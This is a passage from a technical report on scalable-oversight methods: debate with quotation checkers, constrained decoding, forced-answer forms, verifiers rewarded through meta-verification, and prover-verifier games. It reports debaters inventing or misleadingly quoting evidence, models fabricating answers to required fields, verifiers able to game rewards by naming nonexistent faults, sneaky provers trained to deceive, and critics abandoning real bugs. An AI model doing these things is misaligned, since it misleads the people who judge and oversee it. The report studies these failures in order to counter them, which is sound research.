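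*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system from the AI company DeepMind that does much the same without a contest. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and passes the resulting pages to a language model, which drafts several answers, each with a quotation from one page. A second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the drafts, and the user sees the best one beside its quotation. While the first model is quoting, the system restricts it to text that appears on the page.

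People then passed an answer if it was a plausible reply and its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They passed 80 percent of answers to factual questions and 67 percent of answers to questions that asked for an explanation. The others failed even though their quotations were genuine. A program can check whether quoted words appear in a source, but somebody has to read the quotation to decide whether it supports the claim.

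### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. To see how they differ, take the made-up lighthouse keeper again, who coughs for three weeks, gets his pay late once, in March, and burns his sister's letter. A debater makes five claims:

| Claim | Passage cited | Does the passage support it? |
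|---|---|---|
| The keeper coughed for three weeks. | The cough | Yes |
| The owner paid him late in March. | The late payment | Yes |
| The owner never paid him on time. | The late payment | No |
| He burned the owner's letter. | The burning of the letter | No |
| He told the owner he would never work for him again. | None | – |

Precision is 50 percent because two of the four citations support their claims, and recall is 40 percent because two of the five claims have support. Both measures are needed because if the debater deleted the two bad citations but kept the claims, precision would rise to 100 percent while recall stayed at 40 percent.

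Neither measure counts fabrications. Of the three claims without support, only the last is clearly invented. A true claim that the debater forgot to cite would lower recall as much as an invented one. The measures also don't account for what the debater leaves out, so a speech that mentioned only the late payment in March, with the right passage, would score 100 percent on both.

### How the quotation checker worked

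The program that marked quotations in the Tangier debate did only the part of the job that needs no judgement. Khan and colleagues built it to work as follows:

1. The debater puts a pair of tags around any words it is quoting from the story.
2. The program removes the punctuation from the quotation and from the story and turns both into lower case. This step is called normalisation.
3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
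4. If it finds the string, it changes the tags to mark the quotation as verified. Otherwise it marks the quotation as unverified.
5. The judge reads the speech with these labels. On the human judges' screens, verified quotations were green and unverified ones yellow.

The program ignores anything outside the tags. Suppose the lighthouse story contains the line "I never said the owner cheated me," which the keeper speaks to the doctor. These are some of the ways a debater could use it:

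| What the debater writes | Label | Is it a fair quotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged: "I never said the owner cheated me" | Verified | Yes |
| Tagged: "the owner cheated me" | Verified | No, it reverses the meaning |
| Tagged: "I never said … he cheated me" | Unverified | Roughly, but the wording has changed |
| Tagged: "The owner robbed me" | Unverified | No, it is invented |
| Untagged: "The owner robbed me" | None | No, it is invented |

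The second row passes because the program accepts any stretch of the story, including half a sentence. The program also removes punctuation, so a question in the story still matches if the debater quotes it as a statement. The last row gets no label. The researchers meant judges to treat unlabeled quotations as unverified, but a judge had to notice that the label was missing.

The program is an in-loop check that labels false quotations but doesn't block them, so it helps only if the judge pays attention to the labels. At first, the model judges didn't. Khan and colleagues tested this by altering transcripts for 150 questions, for example by marking one side's verified quotations as unverified. Under the original judge prompt, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they altered. In the earlier payoff model, d was close to zero for those judges, even though the program would have detected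 any invented quotation inside tags.

The researchers then rewrote the prompt to explain the labels and stress their importance. The judge's accuracy was then high when the wrong side's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the right side's were. It had started to follow the labels, even when the researchers had made them false. A checker that rejects genuine quotations could therefore make an honest debater lose. The researchers also note that model judges sometimes still treated unverified quotations as true after being told not to. Human judges seem to have needed less prompting, since 81 percent of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

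The labels could also affect which speeches the debaters gave. In the main experiments, a debater wrote 16 drafts of each speech, the program labelled the quotations in every draft, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. If that model took the labels into account, a draft with an invented quotation was less likely to be chosen. Debaters that chose among several drafts used more verified quotations on average than the same models without this selection, and weaker debaters used more fake ones. The count of fakes included only quotations of more than seven words that had no overlap with the story's phrasing. It left out inventions made from real phrases, so it probably understates how often debaters invented quotations.

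### Results of the story debates

The experiments ran between November 2023 and January 2024, and the strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so judges read about the same amount in both formats. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right.

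| | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | – |

For model judges, debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between guessing from the question alone and reading the story.

Khan and colleagues then varied persuasiveness by using different models and different numbers of drafts. More persuasive debaters led the judge to more right answers, while more persuasive consultants led it to fewer. Selecting among drafts helped debaters more when they defended the true answer and consultants more when they defended the false one. The researchers suggest that the consultants had already been trained to argue well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

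In an experiment reported in an appendix, GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters, the consultants and the judge, with the debaters and consultants presenting only arguments, only quotations, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Letting the models add arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer.

This is good evidence that quotations help a judge who can't read the source. It is weaker evidence that the checker helps, because the version without quotations had no labels either. Testing the two separately would require a version in which debaters quote freely and nobody checks. Still, the researchers think their results depend on verified evidence, because without it a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't find out.

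### Citing many sources

A story of a few thousand words is an unusually convenient source because it contains everything relevant and a program can search all of it. For factual questions about the world, a debater must choose among many documents, some of which may be wrong.

In the COVID-19 trials by Rahman and colleagues, models cited sources they had been given on 121 factual claims. Judges recorded an opinion beforehand, so the trials show how often the arguments changed it. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy barely changed it.

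Many judges changed their answers, which that average doesn't show. In 140 consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and 51 percent of those judges ended up wrong. In the 83 consultancies where the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75 percent ended up right. The truth had an advantage, but citations didn't stop lone consultants from misleading half of the first group. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 went from right to wrong in 22.9 percent of all consultancies and 8.6 percent of debates. Judges with sceptical views showed no clear difference between the two formats. Both formats had citations, so comparing them can't show what the citations contributed.

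In *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*, Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) go further and make retrieval part of the debate. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model fetched passages to write from. In their system, PROCLAIM, one model argues that a COVID-19 claim is true and another that it is false. Before the debate, the system splits the claim into smaller statements and searches a collection of medical abstracts for each one. It also searches separately for supporting and opposing evidence, so that both sides have evidence to start with. In each round, each side names a gap in its evidence and proposes a new search, which another model refines. The two sides then swap positions and debate again, and three different models vote on the verdict.

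The researchers removed one component at a time and compared the results on 120 claims. The counts were calculated for this report from the published percentages.

| System | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved passages | 103 | 85.8% |
| PROCLAIM | 98 | 81.7% |
| Without self-criticism after each round | 97 | 80.8% |
| One call to DeepSeek-v3.2 with retrieved passages | 96 | 80.0% |
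| With one judge instead of three | 94 | 78.3% |
| Without swapping sides | 93 | 77.5% |
| Without searches during the debate | 89 | 74.2% |
| Simple debate with retrieval | 86 | 71.7% |

Searching during the debate looks like the most useful component, but the version without it also had a limit of three rounds instead of ten and lacked the rules for stopping early. Its debates averaged 6.0 rounds over the two passes, against 5.5 for the full system, but a hard claim could no longer get extra rounds. The differences between versions are also small compared with the variation between runs. In three runs, the full system's accuracy was 95.0, 81.7 and 79.0 percent.

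The top row shows that a single call to GPT-5-mini, which also plays one of PROCLAIM's two advocates, got five more of the 120 claims right than the full courtroom did. That difference could be chance, but there's no sign here that the contest improved on giving a good model the passages and asking it for an answer. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the longer process leaves a record people can inspect and shows when a verdict is unstable. That may be useful, though the process used about 211,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per claim, against 19,000 for the simple debate.

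Without the searches during the debate, the three judges agreed more often but were less accurate. Agreement between judges who have read the same thin evidence is therefore a poor substitute for checking that evidence.

None of these figures measures how often models fabricate, and PROCLAIM gives them a chance to do so that a system limited to retrieved passages would not. Either side can request an expert witness. If the court agrees, a model testifies as a suitable but fictional specialist, and the judges read the testimony as part of the debate.

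### What a genuine quotation still allows

Selective quotation was a known problem by 2022, when Menick and colleagues reported that their models could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. They suggested debate as one possible remedy, and the error analysis by Khan and colleagues gives some idea of how well it works. Their human judges chose wrongly in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. In 74 percent of the consultancies that went wrong, one cause was that the judge couldn't get the consultant to reveal a key passage. The judge often asked for contrary evidence, but when none came, it was hard to tell an honest consultant who had none from a dishonest one who was hiding it.

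An opponent can supply the missing passage if it finds the passage itself. In 67 percent of the debates that went wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a line that would have settled the question. In 26 percent, the right answer was hard to show with quotations, though a verdict could have more than one cause. Better reading should help debaters choose quotations, so present models might do better than the 2023 models used in these debates. It won't help as much when the answer depends on the whole story rather than a single line.

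A quotation checker misses *false inference* because it checks only the quotation, not the sentence around it. In the lighthouse story, a debater can correctly quote the line about the late payment and add that this is why the keeper left. String matching can confirm the quotation but can't test the causal claim. The label may even make the inference seem better supported than it is, as it did in the Tangier debate.

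Retrieved sources can also be unreliable. GopherCite used the pages Google returned without trying to filter out unreliable ones. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trip models up, and concluded that a claim can be false even when a document supports it well. PROCLAIM tries to address this by scoring each passage from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, then multiplying the two scores. It admits passages that score above 0.5, marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed, and discards the rest. A passage with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it is marked as disputed. The filter is only as good as its credibility scores, and a score that is far too low would shut out good evidence.

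*Citations added after the answer* can give a false picture of where a claim came from. GopherCite writes its answer first and its quotation second. In the paper's notation, with c for the fetched pages,

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c).

The first factor is the probability of the answer given the question and the pages, and the second is the probability of the quotation once the answer is fixed. The model sees the pages before it answers, so it may well have taken the answer from the passage it quotes, but it might also have produced the answer from memory and then looked for support. Menick and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that the evidence is the reason for the claim.

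When a contest assigns sides, the model's answer is fixed before it reads any sources, and it searches for citations to support that answer. Such a citation still gives the judge something to check, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answer by reading the source.

GopherCite could decline a question when the model that scored its drafts gave even the best one a low score. Most of the contests described here don't allow this. Declining just under a third of questions raised the share of good answers from 80 to 90 percent on factual questions and from 67 to 80 percent on requests for explanations. A contest could use a similar score to decide when a debater should concede, but the score would have to measure how well the evidence supports the answer, because a convincing fabrication would score well on persuasiveness.

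### Persuasion with the evidence held fixed

In their October 2026 detective-story study, Liu and colleagues moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, mainly by changing how one side presented its case. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding. None was statistically significant individually, so the study doesn't show which of them works. The padded speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from length alone.

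Speaking order may have mattered as much as style. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60 percent of the time whether or not it was right. If the two groups were about the same size, as the schedule intended, judges were right about 52 percent of the time overall, which is close to chance. But the study used only four stories, and the order was the same in every version of a story, so the first speakers may have had easier cases to argue.

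The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. This difference may not mean that recognising the trick helped them, because the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict. People who had just rejected one side's case may have been more likely to call that side biased.

The reasons people gave for their verdicts offer a more promising lead. People who wrote about physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who concentrated on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may both notice physical evidence and reach better verdicts. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether judges do better when asked to check the evidence behind each argument before deciding.

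## Constrained decoding

The quotation checker in the story debates labelled an invented quotation only after a debater had written it. Constrained decoding can stop the model from writing one. At each step of generation, it blocks every token that would break a formal rule. The rule might require a quotation to match the source, or a citation to name a document that the search returned.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and the model repeats the process with the longer text. Constrained decoding adds a step before the pick, known as masking. A program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For an allowed token,

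new probability = old probability ÷ Z,

where Z is the total old probability of all the allowed tokens.

### Quoting from an index

In the made-up lighthouse story, a debater has to argue that the keeper left over a quarrel with the owner. It opens a quotation, which switches the mask on, and writes "the owner". Suppose those words occur in only two places in the story, "I never said the owner cheated me" and "In March the owner paid him late". If each word is one token, the next step might look like this (the probabilities are made up):

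| Next word | Model's probability | Follows "the owner" in the story? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| robbed | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| cheated | 0.25 | Yes | 0.83 |
| paid | 0.05 | Yes | 0.17 |
| any other word | 0.10 | No | 0 |

Here Z is 0.30, so the probability of "cheated" rises to 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. The mask prevents the debater from writing the fabricated quotation "the owner robbed me", but the debater will probably write "the owner cheated me" instead. This is the same half-sentence that passed the quotation checker, and it is genuine but misleading out of context.

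For a long source, the program needs a fast way to look up which tokens follow the words written so far. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) used an FM-index, a compressed form of the text that supports this lookup and grows only in proportion to the text. In an example from *MindRef* (2024), the index returns "christ", "Greece" and "Johan" after "The", then "U", "G" and "part" once the model has picked "Greece".

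In *From RAG to RICHES*, Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024) let a model alternate between free text and quotations from an indexed version of Wikipedia. Special markers show where a quotation starts and ends, and the mask applies only between them. They tried several kinds of index. In a debate, an index of every stretch of text would let a model quote just "the owner cheated me" from "I never said the owner cheated me", while an index of whole sentences would make it quote the full sentence.

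They also used an index of propositions, which are short statements that a model had rewritten to make sense on their own. For example, "He has 7M followers on Twitter" becomes "Tom Cruise has 7M followers on Twitter". Such an index might have prevented the false attribution in the Tangier debate, because the entries for the narrator's speech would have included his name. But a quotation from the index matches the rewritten text, not necessarily the source, so any mistake in the rewriting would pass as a genuine quotation.

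### Citing only what the search returned

For identifiers, the usual tool is a prefix tree, which stores a list of permitted strings as branching paths. If a search returns documents called logbook-3, logbook-7 and letter-2, then once the model has written "logbook-", the tree allows only 3 or 7. In *GRAFT* (2026), which generates identifiers of scientific papers in this way, the program forces the identifier to end at the end of a path. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) points out that the tree can also leave out real items that are unsuitable, such as old ones. In a debate, the tree could exclude real documents that the search didn't return, which a model might otherwise cite from memory.

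A grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a valid text, can then combine the two kinds of constraint:

- A citation is an identifier followed by a quotation.
- An identifier is logbook-3, logbook-7 or letter-2.
- A quotation is a whole sentence from the document just named.

Without the last rule, a debater could attach a real sentence to the wrong document.

The same approach can also be applied to computer code, where a model may call features that a software library doesn't have. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) describes a model that invented a parameter called "use_line_collection" but produced real parameters with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding made invented features less common on one set of programming tasks, but its effect on two others varied by model. It also raised the average response time from 22.3 to 34.8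 seconds.

### What the guarantee covers

If the index matches the source and the program works correctly, the model cannot output an invented quotation or identifier inside the constrained field, regardless of how it was trained or prompted. The quotation may still be irrelevant, and the model can still fabricate in the free text around it.

The guarantee also depends on the software working correctly. GopherCite used a mask for its quotations, but Menick and colleagues describe their version as an unfinished prototype, and during training they still had to penalise quotations that didn't match the page. Without the mask, their largest model copied perfectly about 75 percent of the time after its first round of training. Some of their example quotations also joined separate passages with "[...]". A rule that allows this guarantees that each piece appears in the source, but not that the joined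 quotation keeps the source's meaning. If the lighthouse story also contained the sentence "The sea robbed me of sleep", a debater could quote "the owner [...] robbed me".

Free text can contradict the quotations beside it. When Jain and colleagues asked who had a baby at 100 in the Bible, the model quoted one statement that Sarah was 90 when Isaac was born and another that Abraham was 100, but then answered "Sarah and Abraham".

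*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines, using only a prompt and no mask to make them back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quotation for 98.0 percent of its claims, but a model grader found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. Most of the other claims had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the supported share rose to 85.1 percent, so most claims that lacked full support were probably not fabrications.

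These results also suggest that a mask would barely help leading models on cooperative tasks, because those models already copy accurately. It could be more useful for a smaller model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which got only 69.0 percent of its quotations right.

A designer can remove free text altogether. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) answers researchers' questions using only passages copied from papers. Choosing the passages is still hard. The paper's best system scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best general language model scored 48.7, on a measure that combines how many of the chosen words are relevant with how many of the relevant words were chosen. Debaters limited to copied passages could present evidence but couldn't explain it.

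Researchers have tested constrained decoding on cooperative tasks, such as answering questions and writing code, but there seems to be no published test of it in a debate, a hostile review or another contest. The guarantee would still hold for a model trained to win, since a blocked token has zero probability however much the model would gain from it. But a debater that can't fabricate inside the constrained field could still do so outside it. A grammar could stop undeclared quotations by banning quotation marks in the free text, but the debater could still make up indirect speech, such as writing that the keeper told the owner he would never work for him again.

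### Valid quotations the model would rarely write

A mask checks whether a valid ending is possible, not how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose a debater can start a quotation in two ways. It strongly prefers start A, but the sentence it is likely to write from there isn't in the story. Start B usually leads to a real sentence. Again the numbers are made up:

| | Start A | Start B |
|---|---|---|
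| Probability of this start | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a valid ending without a mask | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a valid quotation with this start | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Share of the model's own valid quotations | 9% | 91% |
| Share of quotations under masking | 90% | 10% |

Without a mask, the model produces a valid quotation 9.9 percent of the time (0.009 + 0.09), and only about 9 percent of those begin with A. Masking allows both starts because each has at least one valid ending. The masked model therefore starts with A 90 percent of the time, and the mask then forces it into an ending it would rarely have produced.

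In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with the model Mixtral. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to complete 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30 percent.

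This seems to conflict with a proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, that masking never makes the correct answer less likely, as long as the rule permits that answer. The proof holds because each step divides the probability of an allowed token by Z, which is at most 1. In the example above, masking raises the probability of a valid quotation beginning with B from 0.09 to 0.10, but it raises the probability of one beginning with A from 0.009 to 0.90. If the right quotation begins with B, masking is slightly better than no mask but much worse than sampling only from the valid quotations the model produces without a mask, 91 percent of which would begin with B.

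### Restoring the model's own preferences

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to sample valid texts in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It multiplies each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would reach a valid ending if it continued freely from that token, and then rescales. Ordinary masking in effect treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, which is impractical for real texts.

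Park and colleagues estimate c from earlier samples. In the simplest case, the first quotation that begins with A shows that 99 percent of the probability after A led to invalid text, so the program cuts A's weight from 0.9 to 0.009. B keeps its weight of 0.1 until the program samples it, so A's share drops to 0.009/0.109, or about 8 percent. Once the program corrects B's weight to 0.09, A's share settles at 9 percent. Real texts branch far more often, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

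A simpler method is to let the model write without a mask, discard any invalid text and try again. This gives exactly the right distribution, but the example would need about ten attempts per quotation (1/0.099), and a stricter rule could need millions. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the waste by recording which beginnings have already failed.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method Park and colleagues proposed ran up to 20 times slower than masking. Özgü, Wu and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict c. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking and came much closer to the right distribution when they tested it on formal expressions and database queries. The small model needs about 1,000 sample outputs for each new grammar, and it might need retraining for every story in a debate, since each story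 would need its own index.

Even a perfect repair only restores the model's own preferences among real quotations. A debater told to win may well prefer a misleading one.

### Reasoning before filling in the form

Contests often require structured output, such as JSON, a standard layout of named fields that other programs can read. Several studies have found that models reason less accurately when they must answer in such a format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it with a mask. Across six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a mask enforced the XML format.

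The models regained most of the lost accuracy when they answered in free text first and then formatted the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports the same pattern and attributes the loss to models having to produce the format before they have finished reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked output from eleven open models, with the same prompt and format, and found that the mask generally did no harm. On a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of names, a small Qwen model improved from 60.7 to 66.1 percent when a mask applied only to its final answer. A debater should therefore be able to use a constrained quotation field without reasoning worse, if it can think in free text first.

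### Fields with no honest answer

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the rule permits the correct answer. If the correct answer is that no evidence exists, and the form has no place to say so, a model can complete the form only by making something up.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with thirteen models. In one task, the model had to describe how people were reacting to a social-media post. The post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the model didn't receive the text of the replies. It had to respond in prose, in a form that offered an "insufficient evidence" or blank option for every field, or in a form that required an answer. The required fields included an opinion from a fixed list, several themes and a representative reaction. The table gives the share of outputs with fabricated content for five of the models.

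| | Prose | Form with an empty option | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The form explains nearly all of GPT-5.5's fabrication but little of Llama's, since Llama invented reactions almost as often in prose. Opus kept its rate low mostly by refusing to fill in the form, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in all 40 trials. They could refuse in prose because the prompt only requested the form, whereas a mask that enforced it would have blocked such refusals. The study is a preprint by a single researcher and uses artificial examples, so the exact rates may not hold for other tasks.

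In a second task, GPT-5.5 had to summarise a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. It invented a mood for the customer in all 20 trials, because it had to choose one from a list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and it could write "no quote available". A mask that allowed only text from the source would have blocked that honest reply and forced the model to quote something irrelevant, so an index constraint also needs an option to select nothing.

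The same problem arises in hostile review if the form looks like this:

```
faults: at least one of
    quotation: exact text from the paper
    problem: free text
```

This form has no room for "no fault found". A better one would be:

```
notes: free text, which the judge does not see
result: "no fault found", "cannot tell" or "faults found"
faults: only if the result is "faults found"; at least one of
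    section: one of the paper's section numbers
    quotation: exact text from that section, or "none"
    problem: free text
```

The notes come first so the reviewer can reason before it commits to a result. The quotation can be "none" because some real faults are omissions, such as the missing measurement in the speech-processing proposal. The problem description is free text, so the reviewer can still invent a fault there, even beside a genuine quotation.

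The prompt also has to give the exact wording of the options. Suppose a reviewer that hasn't seen them gives a probability of 60 percent to "None", 5 percent to "no fault found" and 35 percent to "faults found". The mask blocks "None" and rescales the other two, so the chance of reporting a fault rises from 35 percent to 87.5 percent (35/40), even though the reviewer's most likely answer was that there was no fault.

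Some models ignore an empty option even when told about it. Usman also enforced the forms with a mask on five open models. In 203 trials where "insufficient evidence" or a blank was available, the models never used it for the opinion, the themes or the representative reaction, but used it 12 times for a less important field about how controversial the post was. Anyone who plans to use such a form in a contest should first test the reviewer on flawless papers and count how often it reports no fault.

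## Separate generators, critics and verifiers

A mask can't stop a hostile reviewer from inventing faults in free text, so designers often add a second model to check the first. The first model, the generator, writes the answer, and the second, the verifier, judges it. Some systems add a critic that checks the verifier's comments.

Checking can be easier than writing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 3,599 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 59 and 61 do. A separate verifier also has no incentive to favor an answer unless the designer gives it one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs. When the researchers asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

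But a verifier can report faults that don't exist, and a critic can drop a valid objection when the other model sounds confident. Either can also make the same mistake as the generator, in which case its agreement with the generator is no evidence that the answer is right.

### Rewarding a verifier for real faults

Shao and colleagues trained their verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. Mathematicians had already scored the proofs used for training. At first the reward was

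R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematicians' score. R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing in this formula depends on which faults the verifier lists. For a flawed proof, it could therefore earn the full reward by giving the right score and naming faults that did not exist.

Meta-verification checks whether the faults that a verifier reports exist, and whether they justify its score. The mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The reward then became

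R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. It is 0 if all the reported faults are spurious and 0.5 if only some are. If none are, it is 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is badly worded or its score doesn't match the faults it lists.

Suppose a proof skips one step and the mathematicians gave it 0.5 (a made-up case). If the meta-verifier grades correctly, the formulas give these rewards:

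| Faults the verifier reports | Its score | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skipped step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A sign error that isn't there | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the verifier loses reward only because its score is wrong. Under the grading rules, the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. It therefore only has to examine the faults that an analysis lists. Shao and colleagues found that models learn this more easily than finding faults from scratch.

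A verifier may also judge a fatal error likely without being able to locate it. If it reports no faults and gives the proof 1, its reward is 0. If it invents a fault and gives the proof 0, it gets a reward only if the meta-verifier wrongly accepts the fault. Read literally, the rules also allow it to give a score of 0 without naming a fault. That score wouldn't match the empty list of faults, so R_meta, and therefore the reward, would be 0.5. It is unclear whether the trained meta-verifier grades such answers that way.

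On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that gave these grades had also supplied the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to satisfy that grader. The average also doesn't show how many faults were invented. A grade of 0.85 could mean that 15 percent of analyses listed only spurious faults, or that 30 percent mixed real and spurious ones. Grades from mathematicians before and after this training would be stronger evidence. Still, the unchanged accuracy shows that counting correct verdicts can completely miss a change in the reasons given for them.

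The proof-writing model had to assess its own work too. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the quality of the self-assessment. Suppose a proof is either fully correct, with probability p, or fatally flawed. If the model calls it correct, its average reward is p. If it reports a fatal error instead, it earns 0.76 when the proof is in fact correct, and 0.24 when the proof is flawed and the reported error is real. The average is

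0.76p + 0.24(1 − p),

which is greater than p whenever p is below 0.5. A model that doubts its own proof therefore gains by reporting the problem, much as a debater does when a contest rewards conceding.

The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts who marked its proofs. This is good evidence for the training method as a whole, though it can't show how much meta-verification contributed.

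Other groups have since used the same kind of reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies it to a verifier that explains what is wrong with an image. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies it to proofs and adds a stricter rule, which accepts a proof only if eight runs of the verifier all accept it. If each run had an independent 40 percent chance of spotting a certain flaw, at least one of the eight would spot it 98 percent of the time. But if each run also had an independent 5 percent chance of rejecting a correct proof, the rule would reject 34 percent of correct proofs. Runs of one model on one proof aren't independent, so both figures are probably too high.

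### Training a verifier on deliberate falsehoods

A verifier can also learn from a model trained to fool it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains one model to play both a helpful prover, which is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover, which is rewarded for convincing but incorrect ones. The verifier trains on solutions from both and learns to tell which are correct.

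The training aims for completeness, meaning that the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and soundness, meaning that no sneaky prover can get it to accept a wrong one. The researchers limited soundness to sneaky provers from the same model family as the helpful one, because the verifier would be judging answers from that family. A model from another family might still fool it.

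The prover-verifier game rewards one side for presenting falsehoods as true, yet it can produce a more reliable verifier because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. The verifier's reward comes from the known answers, so it loses by rejecting a correct solution. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained was instead rewarded based on the judge's votes, so it could gain by attacking correct answers.

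*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from explaining it. A solver finds the answer, a faithful translator writes a convincing proof of it, and a sneaky translator writes one for a wrong answer. The researchers give the sneaky translator the correct answer so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator stays faithful to the solver and the verifier achieves completeness and soundness. In equilibrium, neither the verifier nor the translators can gain by changing strategy, given that the verifier commits to its strategy first. Like the proofs about debate, this proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce in the disputes where people would most want a verifier.

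### Critics that speculate or give in

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) split code review between a reviewer, which comments on the code, and a critic, which challenges the comments. The two exchange messages until they agree, for at most five rounds. A coder changes the code only after this exchange ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all three roles.

The researchers tested reviewing separately on 100 real code changes. GPT-5.2 matched the models' comments against human reviewers' comments. The F1 score combines the share of the models' comments that matched a human comment with the share of human comments that the models matched.

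| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, first version | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Three reviewers and a model that merges their reviews | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Reviewer and critic, with a rule about evidence | 0.533 |

At first, a reviewer paired with a critic scored lower than a reviewer alone. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug. GPT-5.2 marked three of the five comments as fabricated, but it used that word for comments that were merely thin or speculative, so some of them may not be fabrications as defined here.

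In another case, the reviewer approved a change that contained a real bug. The critic raised the problem, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The final review didn't mention the bug.

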